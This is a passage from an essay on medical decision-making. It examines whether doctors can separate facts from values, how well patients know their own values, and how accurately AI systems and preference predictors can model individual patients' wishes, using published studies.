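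In McCulloch's case the cardiologist's judgment may have been mostly factual, since she saw little for the drugs to treat. But the same legal test applies when a doctor rules out a treatment because she thinks its benefits aren't worth its side effects. Suppose a urologist and a responsible body of her colleagues thought surgery was unreasonable for low-risk prostate cancer because it so often causes leakage and impotence. She would have no duty to mention surgery, even to a man who cared little about those side effects and couldn't bear to live with an untreated cancer. However, the judges accepted that talking with a patient can lengthen or shorten the list of reasonable treatments, so she may need to ask him what matters to him before deciding what to offer.

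The choice of outcomes to mention raises the same problem. In *The Weather Report Model of Informed Consent* (1980), the sociologist Charles Lidz compared the ideal of an adviser who gives only facts to a telephone weather report, which gives the chance of rain and lets the caller decide whether to go on a picnic. Lidz drew on observations of 71 patients being assessed at a university psychiatric hospital, where the staff behaved differently. One clinician told a woman who couldn't decide whether to admit herself that only one bed was free and that somebody would soon take it. This gave her a fact about her options, but it also put pressure on her. Lidz concluded that in practice nobody can clearly separate informing patients from pressuring them.

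The staff came close to reporting facts without judging values on one minor decision, which was whether a patient would let the hospital send their details to the county. The hospital didn't mind either way. The observers saw nine patients make this choice, and several were baffled. One woman asked whether agreeing would benefit the hospital, and the clinician replied, "I don't want to influence you." She refused, then told an observer she had wondered whether refusing would make her an involuntary patient. Nobody had explained that the choice was between her privacy and the county's need for statistics.

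Nine decisions at one hospital are weak evidence, and the staff explained this one badly, partly because they didn't care what was decided. But a better explanation would not have been neutral. As Lidz pointed out, a clinician who described the effects on privacy would have implied that privacy mattered. A urologist who lists death, leakage and loss of erections likewise implies that these outcomes should matter to the patient's decision. She also has to choose how to describe each outcome. In the ProtecT trial, surgery halved the share of men whose cancer spread, which means it prevented spread in about 5 men in every 100 over 15 years. Both descriptions are accurate, but "halved" makes surgery sound more effective.

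### Words that already include a recommendation

Veatch later also criticized doctors' vocabulary, arguing that medicine can't "indicate" anything. Research can show that a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack. A doctor who calls the drug "medically indicated" is also judging that the benefit is worth the side effects and the trouble of taking it, which research can't show. He objected similarly to "medical necessity", "treatments of choice" and "doctor's orders". The phrase "unnecessary biopsy" has the same problem. In the threshold calculation it means a biopsy that finds no high-grade cancer, but a man who is reassured by a clear result may not consider his biopsy unnecessary.

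The Danish physician Henrik Wulff distinguished four components of clinical reasoning: biological knowledge, evidence from experience, an empathic understanding of the patient, and ethics. He thought these were too entangled for a doctor to give patients only the facts, and that clinical practice therefore always involves some paternalism. That goes too far if it means that doctors can't separate any of their value judgments from the rest. A urologist who advises against a biopsy can tell her patient that his risk is 8% and that she uses a threshold of 10%, and he can then disagree with the threshold. But she can do this only if she notices that she is using a threshold, which she may no longer do after years of practice.

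### How language models respond to stated preferences

AI advisers have defaults of this kind too. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested four language models on two cases from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu gave each model each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 statements from the patient, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." Each time, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its recommendation was from 1 to 5. For eight of the statements, Basu had predicted whether the rating should rise or fall.

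| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

The largest possible change was 4 points, so the models' ratings moved by 13% to 27% of the maximum. (Basu's text also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't match the paper's index.) Yet every usable answer to a stated preference recorded that the model had acknowledged the patient's values. Basu also tested several revised instructions on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. When the model had to list the patient's values before recommending anything, its ratings moved slightly less. When it had to score each option against several criteria, five of the eight changes went in the predicted direction instead of four,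 a difference small enough to be chance.

These results don't show that the models ignored patients. Nobody knows how far a recommendation *should* move, and a model that starts at 2 can become only one point more cautious. The average also includes four statements, such as a wish to hear all the options, that Basu didn't expect to change how aggressive the treatment was. This is a pilot study with two cases, one run of each, and ratings supplied by the models themselves. Newer models have since replaced all four models it tested.

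The differences between the models' defaults may matter more. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation in the heart case at 4, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2. Some of that gap could come from how the models use the scale or estimate the treatments' effects, but some probably reflects different trade-offs between benefit and risk. A patient who states no preferences then gets whichever trade-off the clinic's model makes.

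### What an adviser needs to know about the person

An adviser therefore needs to know something about a person's values even to report the facts well. The urologist can't describe everything researchers have found about three treatments, so she has to guess which findings might change the man's mind. If he dreads wearing a pad, he needs the figures on leakage in detail. If he watched his father die of prostate cancer, he probably needs to hear more about how often surveillance catches a cancer that has started to advance.

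An AI system that misjudges a patient's values may explain the wrong facts, leaving him less reliable about the relevant ones than the experts are. This complicates the best defense of the old division of labor, in which the system explains the facts fully and the patient chooses.

A system with a model of a patient's values can give him a shorter and more useful explanation, so developers have a reason to build such models long before anyone proposes that an AI system should make the decision. The same model could then recommend a treatment with little extra work. Even if it is only used to tailor explanations, its errors can affect his choice. If it wrongly records that he no longer cares about sex, the system may leave out the figures on erections, and he can't correct an omission he doesn't know about.

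A rough division between facts and values can still guide practice. How often surgery causes leakage and how bad it would be to live with are different questions, even if researchers' values affect how they study and report the first. *Inductive risk*, a paper on whether this kind of argument refutes value-freedom, treats value-freedom as an ideal that scientists should follow "as much as possible". Brown objects that the ideal is all or nothing, so any compromise abandons it. He may be right about the philosophical thesis, but a urologist doesn't need complete value-freedom. She only has to identify her largest value judgments and let the patient make them.

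Rudner thought scientists should be precise about their value judgments, because otherwise they will make those judgments haphazardly. Lidz wanted doctors to give advice openly, while applying little pressure and presenting the alternatives, since their opinions will show in their choice of facts anyway. The urologist could do both by telling the man that his risk is about 15%, and that she would do a biopsy at 10% because she thinks a missed cancer is about nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. This goes well beyond reporting the facts, but it lets him reply that he considers a missed cancer only three times worse. His threshold would then be 25%, which is above his risk, so he could reasonably decline.

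## What it means to know one's own values, and how well people do

If the man with prostate cancer tells his urologist that a missed cancer would be only three times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, she will normally take his word for it. The argument from divided knowledge assumes she is right to, because its third premise is that he knows his own values better than she does. Few people would dispute that premise, but "knowing your values" can mean several things, and people are much better at some of them than at others.

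### Five things a person might know

| What he might know | The question it answers | What would show that he was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| His present preference | Which treatment does he want now? | Almost nothing, if he is sincere |
| His future choice | Would he still refuse surgery if his PSA rose next year? | What he does next year |
| What will satisfy him | How content would he be if he had to live with leakage? | How he feels when it happens |
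| What is good for him | Which treatment would make his life go best? | This depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers dispute |
| What he would endorse on reflection | What would he want if he were calm and well informed and had thought it through? | His verdict once he had done so |

A patient can know what he wants now without knowing whether he will still want it later or what would satisfy him. Suppose the man is frightened and asks for surgery on the day of his diagnosis. He is right about his present preference. He also tells the urologist that he will never change his mind, but he is wrong, because after a month's wait he would choose surveillance. He has the operation at once, and it leaves him with some leakage and no erections. He had expected these effects to make him miserable, but two years later he is content, so he was also wrong about what would satisfy him.

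His contentment doesn't settle whether the surgery was good for him. He and his wife have stopped touching each other, and although he has got used to that too, many people would say his life is worse for it. If he had thought the choice through calmly, he would have said he didn't want one bad week to determine the next twenty years.

The third premise looks obvious when "values" means present preferences. But a patient who misunderstands his options can report his preference accurately and still ask for a treatment that defeats his aims. What he would endorse on reflection is a better guide to his values, though much harder for him to know.

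### Two reasons for taking someone's word

*First-person authority* is the special standing a person's own word has on what they think, want or value. On the *evidential view*, the man has this standing because he has more evidence about himself than anyone else. He has been present for all 62 years of his life, and he has thoughts he never tells anyone. If that is the whole explanation, he could lose his authority to an observer who had better evidence or drew better conclusions from it.

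The philosopher Richard Moran defends a different explanation, the *agential view*. His *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), a summary of his book on self-knowledge, separates two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. People answer a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering something about themselves, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. When the urologist asks whether he wants surgery, the man normally thinks about the tumor, the leakage and his grandchildren and makes up his mind, rather than searching his past behavior for clues. His answer has authority because he is settling the question, however well or badly he observes himself.

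A better observer can't take this authority away. Even if an AI system correctly predicted his answer, he would still have to make the decision himself.

However, the agential view covers less than it might seem to. Deciding can't make it true that the man will be content with leakage in two years, or that surgery is good for him. Even his decisions don't always settle what he will do. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who resolves to quit but also has to be realistic about himself. Similarly, a patient may firmly intend to have every blood test but have missed appointments for years, and his urologist may reasonably trust his record over his word. The view also fits decisions better than it fits dread. The man finds that he dreads incontinence rather than deciding to, and thinking it over may not change that.

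The agential view also doesn't support the third premise, which is about knowledge. If the man's word settles what he wants because he is the one deciding, he has that authority whether or not he knows himself better than others do. Evidence about how accurately people know themselves is therefore relevant to who can find out what he wants, but it doesn't affect his authority to settle it.

### Predicting one's own feelings

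When a patient prefers one treatment to another, much of his reason is how he expects to feel. Psychologists call this kind of prediction *affective forecasting*, and people often do it badly. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, had undergraduates predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. As the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) describes, some women saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much a woman they had never met had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment much more accurately.

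In a second experiment, students predicted how they would feel about a peer's criticism of their personality. Those who knew only how someone else had felt on receiving the criticism predicted more accurately than those who had read it. Participants in both experiments expected the opposite result, and the women in the first experiment said afterwards that they would still rather have the photograph and profile of their next date.

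These were small experiments, with 25 people in the first and 88 in the second, and five minutes with a stranger is very different from fifteen years with a damaged bladder. They show that other people's experience is good evidence about our own. The woman whose experience helped another woman predict her enjoyment knew nothing about her, but had already met the man. The experiments therefore don't show that other people know us well, although the Harvard Gazette concluded that others know more about our happiness than we do. A urologist can collect evidence from former patients' experience in the same way.

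People make similar errors about illness. *Decision-making strategies*, a paper on healthcare training, reports ratings on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). People not on dialysis guessed that life on it would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. For life with a colostomy, where the bowel empties into a bag outside the body, the corresponding ratings were 0.80 and 0.92. The usual explanation is that healthy people don't foresee how they will adapt, and the gap narrows when researchers prompt them to think about adapting.

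The patients' ratings are an imperfect measure, since *Misimagining the Unimaginable* concludes that patients misreport their well-being and healthy people mispredict it. The errors also don't always run in the same direction. *Divergent directions of bias* gives the example of patients with kidney failure who underestimate how burdensome years of dialysis will be. So a urologist can't just tell every man that it will be better than he fears.

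Psychologists also disagree about how badly people mispredict their feelings. *Accuracy and artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argued that some of the apparent error comes from how researchers word their questions. People asked to predict how they will feel after an event may instead predict how they will feel *about* it, and researchers then compare that prediction with how they feel in general. A reply, *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out studies that contradicted them and miscoding others. According to *The hedonic expectancy gap*, a more recent paper, newer reviews confirm that people mispredict their feelings, although the studies measure this in different ways.

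Levine and colleagues' distinction is useful in the clinic even if it explains only part of the error. The man may correctly predict that he would hate wearing a pad whenever he thought about it, but misjudge how often he would think about it.

### Noticing and explaining one's own choices

Experiments on *choice blindness* seemed to show that people can be wrong even about what they have just chosen. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which participants looked at pairs of women's faces, chose the more attractive one and explained why. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to detect 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified "their" choice by features that only the rejected face had. Later experiments reported the same effect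 with political and moral attitudes, which are closer to what a patient's decision depends on.

But people can notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran a computer version with 64 people, each of whom saw 8 swaps in 30 rounds. In the first experiment, which used color photographs, 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time but correctly identified 84% afterwards, with few false alarms. Ten participants never reported a swap, yet they later identified 6.7 of the 8 on average, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

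The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like the original, and supports this explanation less well. Its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, and they never reported about a quarter of all swaps. Their pupils widened even for those, but pupils can probably respond to something odd without the person realizing what was odd. Choice blindness is therefore probably less common than the 87% figure suggests, though it may still happen when the options look alike.

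Grassi and colleagues also confirmed that people will invent reasons. Eight of the ten participants who never reported a swap said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. A patient who doesn't like to contradict a doctor might do the same if the doctor misremembered which treatment he had asked for.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested more directly whether people know how they weigh things. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two movies to watch. The options differed on nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. Other people saw the same choices and earned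 a bonus for accurately estimating the weights. The table shows the average correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Who estimated the weights | Homes | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| The person who had made the choices | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| A paid observer who saw the choices | 0.63 | 0.32 |

A second study of homes, without observers, found a correlation of 0.86. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44. About half the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the correlation of 0.80 only to 0.75.

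These results support the evidential view, because people knew more about their own weights than strangers could infer from the same behavior. But individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. So a urologist can't judge how well a patient knows himself by how confident the patient sounds.

The method also has a limit. Morris and colleagues counted people as wrong when their reports disagreed with a statistical model of their choices, so the study cannot show that people know their weights better than such a model does. (Whether an AI system can predict a person's choices better than the paid observers did is a separate empirical question.)

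### Answers that depend on the question

Renting a home is familiar, but most men who choose a treatment for prostate cancer do so only once, and they may have no settled sense of how much each consideration matters to them. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them.

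In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

The gamblers chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. When they then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when setting a price, but pay more attention to the odds when choosing. Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiments reran them with stronger incentives, but the preference reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated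 them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that a cancer patient doesn't have.

Slovic opens with a joke in which a baseball umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." This may sound like the agential view, since the call makes the pitch what it is, but on Moran's account a person makes up his mind by weighing reasons. The gamblers' answers changed with the form of the question, which nobody would offer as a reason for preferring a bet. A urologist might likewise get different answers by asking the man which treatment he wants and by asking how many months of life he would give up to stay continent, and neither answer is clearly the true one. A value model trained on only one kind of question would have the same bias as the answers.

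The two bets were equally good on average, so a small influence could change which one people chose. A change of wording probably wouldn't sway Groll's patient, who would rather die than lose a toe. But doctors are most willing to leave a decision to patients' preferences when the options are medically close, as they often are in low-risk prostate cancer. Those may also be the decisions in which patients' preferences depend most on how the question is worded.

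### How long wishes last

People who write an advance directive, which records the care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves, assume their wishes will last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that followed such wishes over time. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Wishes were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without serious illness, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it.

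Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients and reached a different conclusion. In ten of those studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

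The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and the share of such patients can only grow as researchers ask more often. If 10% of patients changed their answer at each new round, regardless of earlier changes, a study that asked twice would find 10% of them unstable and one that asked seven times would find 47%. Some of those patients would have changed their answer once and then returned to their first one.

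Few studies show whether patients' values stay the same when their preferences change, because most track wishes about specific treatments. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of research on the last year of life, found only four studies of broader goals. Murali and colleagues compared goals with preferences and found that goals such as living longer or being comfortable changed about as often as preferences did. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift toward aggressive treatment, which suggests a change in beliefs. In others, changes were associated with depression or hopelessness, and it is hard to say whether a depressed patient's values have changed or the depression is hiding them.

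Changing your mind doesn't mean you were mistaken before. A man who wants every possible treatment in March and only comfort in June may have known what he cared about both times. Such changes are mainly a problem for anyone who has to predict his wishes or rely on an old record of them, including the man himself. They matter less when he can decide now.

### How much of the premise survives

A defender of the third premise can reply that errors about future feelings are not errors about values. How the man would feel after two years of leakage is a fact about him, but it is also a fact about the consequences of surgery. Evidence could in principle establish it, so an adviser might know it better than he does. People also care about things for reasons other than how they will feel. Groll's patient might keep his toe even if he accepted that people who lose one are happier than they expected.

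This reply works for only some of what the man cares about, because some of his values rest on forecasts. He may give leakage so much weight only because he expects it to make him miserable. His urologist can find out by telling him how former patients have felt about it. If he then worries less, she has corrected a forecast. If he says he would find a pad degrading even once he was used to it, he has told her something about his values that other patients' reports could not refute. He may also dismiss the reports, as the women in Gilbert and colleagues' experiment did when they asked for the photograph instead.

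The premise that a layperson knows his own values is safest for his present preferences. Others can't easily know these better than he does, partly because he is the one making up his mind. There is also some evidence that he knows how he weighs things, at least better than strangers who have seen him make the same kind of choice many times. The premise is weakest for what will satisfy him, because other people's experience may predict that better than he can. These experiments don't test whether he knows what is good for him or what he would endorse on reflection, since researchers would first need a way to establish the right answer.

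In the worked example, the man had a 0.90 chance of being right about his own values, and his urologist had a 0.68 chance of being right about them. If nothing else changed, she would be the better person to decide once his chance fell below about 0.81. 0.90 is plausible for what he wants today but probably too high for how he will feel in two years. Her experience with other patients might also raise her chance of being right about how he will feel then.

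## How accurately AI can model a person's values

The worked example also needs a realistic figure for how often a value model is right about a patient. Researchers have published many such figures since 2024, most between 60% and 85%. The meaning of each figure depends on what the researchers counted as the right answer.

Researchers usually test how well a model knows a person's values by asking the person questions, having the model predict the answers, and counting the matches. Suppose a model predicts that the man with prostate cancer would rather have surgery, and he says he would rather have surveillance. The researchers would mark the model wrong even if he had misread the question or would have answered differently an hour later, because they treat his answers as correct. He scores 100% by definition, so a model can at best tie with him. This kind of test therefore can't show whether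 he or the model knows his values better, because it doesn't test him.

### Yardsticks that the person could also fail

A fair contest needs a standard that the man and the model could both get wrong. There are three obvious candidates.

| Yardstick | What the man and the model would both predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later choice | Which treatment he will ask for in a month | The later choice may be the mistaken one |
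| Later satisfaction or regret | How he will feel about his treatment in two years | He only experiences the treatment he had |
| Considered judgment | What he will want once he has heard the facts and thought them over | Somebody has to decide how much information and thought is enough |

A person's later choices are the easiest evidence to collect for checking an AI's model of their values. Researchers would have to hide the model's prediction from the person, because people sometimes change their choices to fit a prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found this in experiments with 1,305 participants.

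Satisfaction is harder to interpret because, even if he is content two years after surgery, he might have been more content with surveillance, and nobody can observe that. A trial that assigns treatments at random, as ProtecT did, can show which group was happier on average, but not how he would have felt with the other treatment.

Considered judgment comes closest to what most people mean by someone's values. The patient's own verdict is still the standard for accuracy, but he reaches it after reflection, so his first answer can turn out to be wrong. However, two sensible ways of reflecting might lead him to different verdicts. He might choose surveillance after a week with a booklet of survival figures, but surgery after an afternoon with men who had chosen it, and it isn't clear that either verdict is the real one.

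The measures of accuracy can also conflict. The frightened man who had surgery at once would have chosen surveillance if he had taken a month to decide, and two years later he was content with the surgery. A model that predicted surveillance would have matched his considered judgment but not what he did.

### How consistent people are with themselves

A person's *test-retest consistency*, the share of answers they repeat when asked the same questions again later, is a useful benchmark for a model's accuracy. Researchers often treat it as a ceiling, because if someone repeats only 80% of their answers after two weeks, it seems unreasonable to expect a model to match more than 80% of them. A model could in principle exceed it, however.

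In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked a broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans to read pairs of short life stories and choose which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described an imaginary person's work, family, income and death. Four weeks later, 2,051 of the participants saw one of their pairs again, and they chose the same story 74% of the time.

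The researchers' explanation is that people follow a settled preference about 70% of the time and choose at random about 30% of the time. Half of the random choices match the preference by luck, so a given choice matches it about 85% of the time. Two choices by the same person agree if both match the preference or both miss it, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 74% of the time. A model that always predicted people's settled preferences would match 85% of their choices, because only the people's choices would be partly random. It would therefore predict what people choose today better than their own choices from a month ago do.

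*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the general rule that a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. In the life-story study, people's first and second choices had a correlation of 0.49, whose square root is 0.70. When two options are about equally popular, a correlation of 0.70 means 85% agreement, so the two calculations give the same limit.

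If a model predicted people's answers more accurately than their own earlier answers did, that would therefore be some evidence that it captured their settled preferences better than a single answer does. But this reasoning assumes that every changed answer is noise. A man who asks for surgery in March and surveillance in April may have spent the month thinking. In that case he would, on Moran's account, have made up his mind, and a model that still predicted surgery would be out of date.

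### Knowing people in general

Abdel Haq and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 choose between the same pairs of lives, without knowing who the participants were. The table compares how well its choices and other methods predict what one participant would choose. The figures for GPT-5.4 are converted from correlations, and the last row follows from the researchers' estimate of how often people choose at random.

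| Basis for the prediction | Share of choices predicted |
|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% |
| Another participant's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4's choice | 66–68% |
| The life that most people really prefer | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks earlier | 74% |
| The person's settled preference, if anyone knew it | 85% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a stranger's choice better than another participant did, because participants have tastes of their own and sometimes choose carelessly. GPT-5.4 was more consistent, and it picked the majority's favorite in an estimated 86% to 92% of pairs. This means it can predict what Americans generally want, but in an average pair, about 20% of people really preferred the less popular life, and a model that always follows the majority is wrong about all of them.

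To go beyond 71%, a model has to know something about the individual. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about matters such as money, risk and long life, but neither step helped much. They wrote that it would be wrong to conclude that these models "know our preferences better than we do ourselves", and that their study could not establish whether models can predict particular individuals' preferences.

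This kind of knowledge would give a urologist a good idea of what most men with low-risk prostate cancer want, but the clinical guideline already provides a default for them. A man who can't bear to live with an untreated cancer is in the minority, and a model based only on the majority's preferences would mispredict his with some confidence.

### Relatives and preference predictors

Doctors have long needed to predict what individuals want, because some patients lack *capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A *surrogate*, often a spouse or an adult child, then decides for them. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. In a 2006 review, Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly only about 68% of the time.

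A *patient preference predictor* makes the same prediction from data about the population or the patient. Starke and colleagues built an early one with machine learning (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, *NEJM AI*, 2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict only whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used data that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added information about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained each version on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest.

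The best average accuracy was 70.6%, hardly better than the 68% in the older review, but that review covered different questions and people. The comparison within the study is more informative. All three versions, even the one given only demographic facts, predicted participants' wishes better than the participants' own partners did.

NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that learns a person's priorities from a series of scenarios and applies them to new medical decisions. It reports a much higher figure, 86.7% agreement with participants in an early prototype, but doesn't give the number of participants or the decisions they faced, so the figure is weak evidence.

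Systems that predict patients' preferences are hard to test on the incapacitated patients they are meant for. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that there may be no record of what the patient wanted, and the patient can't confirm a prediction while incapacitated. Some patients die or never regain capacity. Those who recover may have been changed by the illness, so their answer may differ from the one they would have given before it.

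Researchers therefore ask people who still have capacity about hypothetical scenarios and compare their answers with the predictions. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying patients who are about to lose capacity. A model would use only older data about them, and researchers would check its predictions against what the patients say shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. If the patients had written down years earlier what they expected to want, the same design could also test how well they predicted their own wishes.

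For an unconscious patient, a model only has to predict the patient's wishes more accurately than the surrogate does, though whether following its prediction would respect the patient is a separate ethical question. The man with prostate cancer can speak for himself, and a model that predicted his wishes more accurately than his wife could might still be much less accurate than he is.

### Simulations built from interviews

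*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested individual prediction across many questions by simulating each of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, and the person also completed surveys and experiments. The researchers gave a language model some of this material and had it answer other questions as that person would. In the paper's November 2026 version, the model was Claude Opus 5.5.

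The table shows how often the predictions matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, using a smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
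| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer scores about 20 points below people's own consistency. Using the interview and survey together closed two thirds of that gap, and the specially trained model closed almost four fifths.

Unlike GPT-5.4 in the life-story study, these simulations captured what was particular to each person. Simulations given only demographic details matched the person 61% of the time and matched a generic simulation, which had no information about any individual, 75% of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

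The interview-based simulations kept most of their gain with much less than two hours of conversation. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the simulations still matched 67.1% of answers. The remaining 20% amounted to about 24 minutes, roughly the length of a medical appointment, though excerpts from a two-hour interview probably cover more topics than a 24-minute interview would. Participants stated the answer outright in their interviews for only about one question in ten. For about four in ten, they said something from which the model could infer it. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

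The original version of this paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues describe what appears to be the same result as "an accuracy" of about 85%, which sounds as if the simulations got 85% of the answers right. In the newer figures, the best Claude simulation matched 72.8% of people's answers, while people matched 79.5% of their own. The simulation therefore did 92% as well as people did (72.8 ÷ 79.5), but it still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

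The simulations also made people seem more typical than they are. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants and 0.38 among the simulations that used both interview and survey answers. A value model with this fault would rely too much on what sort of person the patient seemed to be.

The weakest results came from five economic games, in which participants' choices affected how much money they received. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations that used interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulations favored the choices that earned the most money more than the participants did. The specially trained model had a lower error of 0.24, but it achieved this by predicting the same answer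 for nearly everyone.

Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when something is at stake. If so, this seriously limits models of patients. A man may tell an interviewer he would put up with anything to see his grandchildren grow up, then refuse an operation because it could leave him incontinent.

The survey results can support opposite conclusions about who should decide. In the worked example, the patient had a 0.80 chance of being right about the facts and the AI system had a 0.95 chance. On the best-decider premise, the system should therefore decide if its accuracy about his values is more than 84% of his own (0.80 ÷ 0.95). If his present answers are the standard, he scores 100% and the simulation scores 72.8%, so he should decide. If we treat his consistency over two weeks as his accuracy,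 the simulation is 92% as accurate as he is, so the system should decide. This second calculation depends on assuming that he made a mistake whenever he changed his answer. Neither calculation should be used in a clinic, because survey answers are very different from treatment decisions.

### Past choices and written instructions

A two-hour interview is a slow way to tell an AI system about someone. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two quicker ways, showing the system some of the person's past choices and giving it instructions the person had written.

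The researchers recruited American adults online and analyzed the results of 267. Each participant first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries that offered sums of money with stated probabilities. With those choices in view, participants then wrote instructions in their own words for an AI system that would later choose lotteries for them. Next they decided whether to hand their decisions to a system that would see their choices or to one that would see their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the AI. Their bonus could depend on a choice made by either system, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

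| What the prediction used | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that the AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The AI in the first four rows was Claude Opus 4.5. The average difference, 74% versus 71%, is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, the instructions did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

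Claude predicted 65% of the choices without knowing anything about the person, so the 13 choices added only 9 percentage points and the instructions added 6. The gains were small partly because some questions were easy. When one lottery was plainly better, the system that saw the choices was right 99% of the time and the one that saw the instructions was right 95% of the time. On the other questions, both systems scored between 66% and 70%.

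Most of the improvement came from a few choices. Two choices on harder questions were enough to match the score from the written instructions, but two on easy questions raised the score only to 68%, because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

Some of the harder questions tested for a well-known inconsistency. Many people prefer a guaranteed sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so standard theory predicts the same preference both times. Participants could show up to four reversals of this general kind. Each reversal lowered the score of the system with the instructions by about 4 points and the score of the system with the choices by less than 3. The two systems did about equally well for people who showed no reversals.

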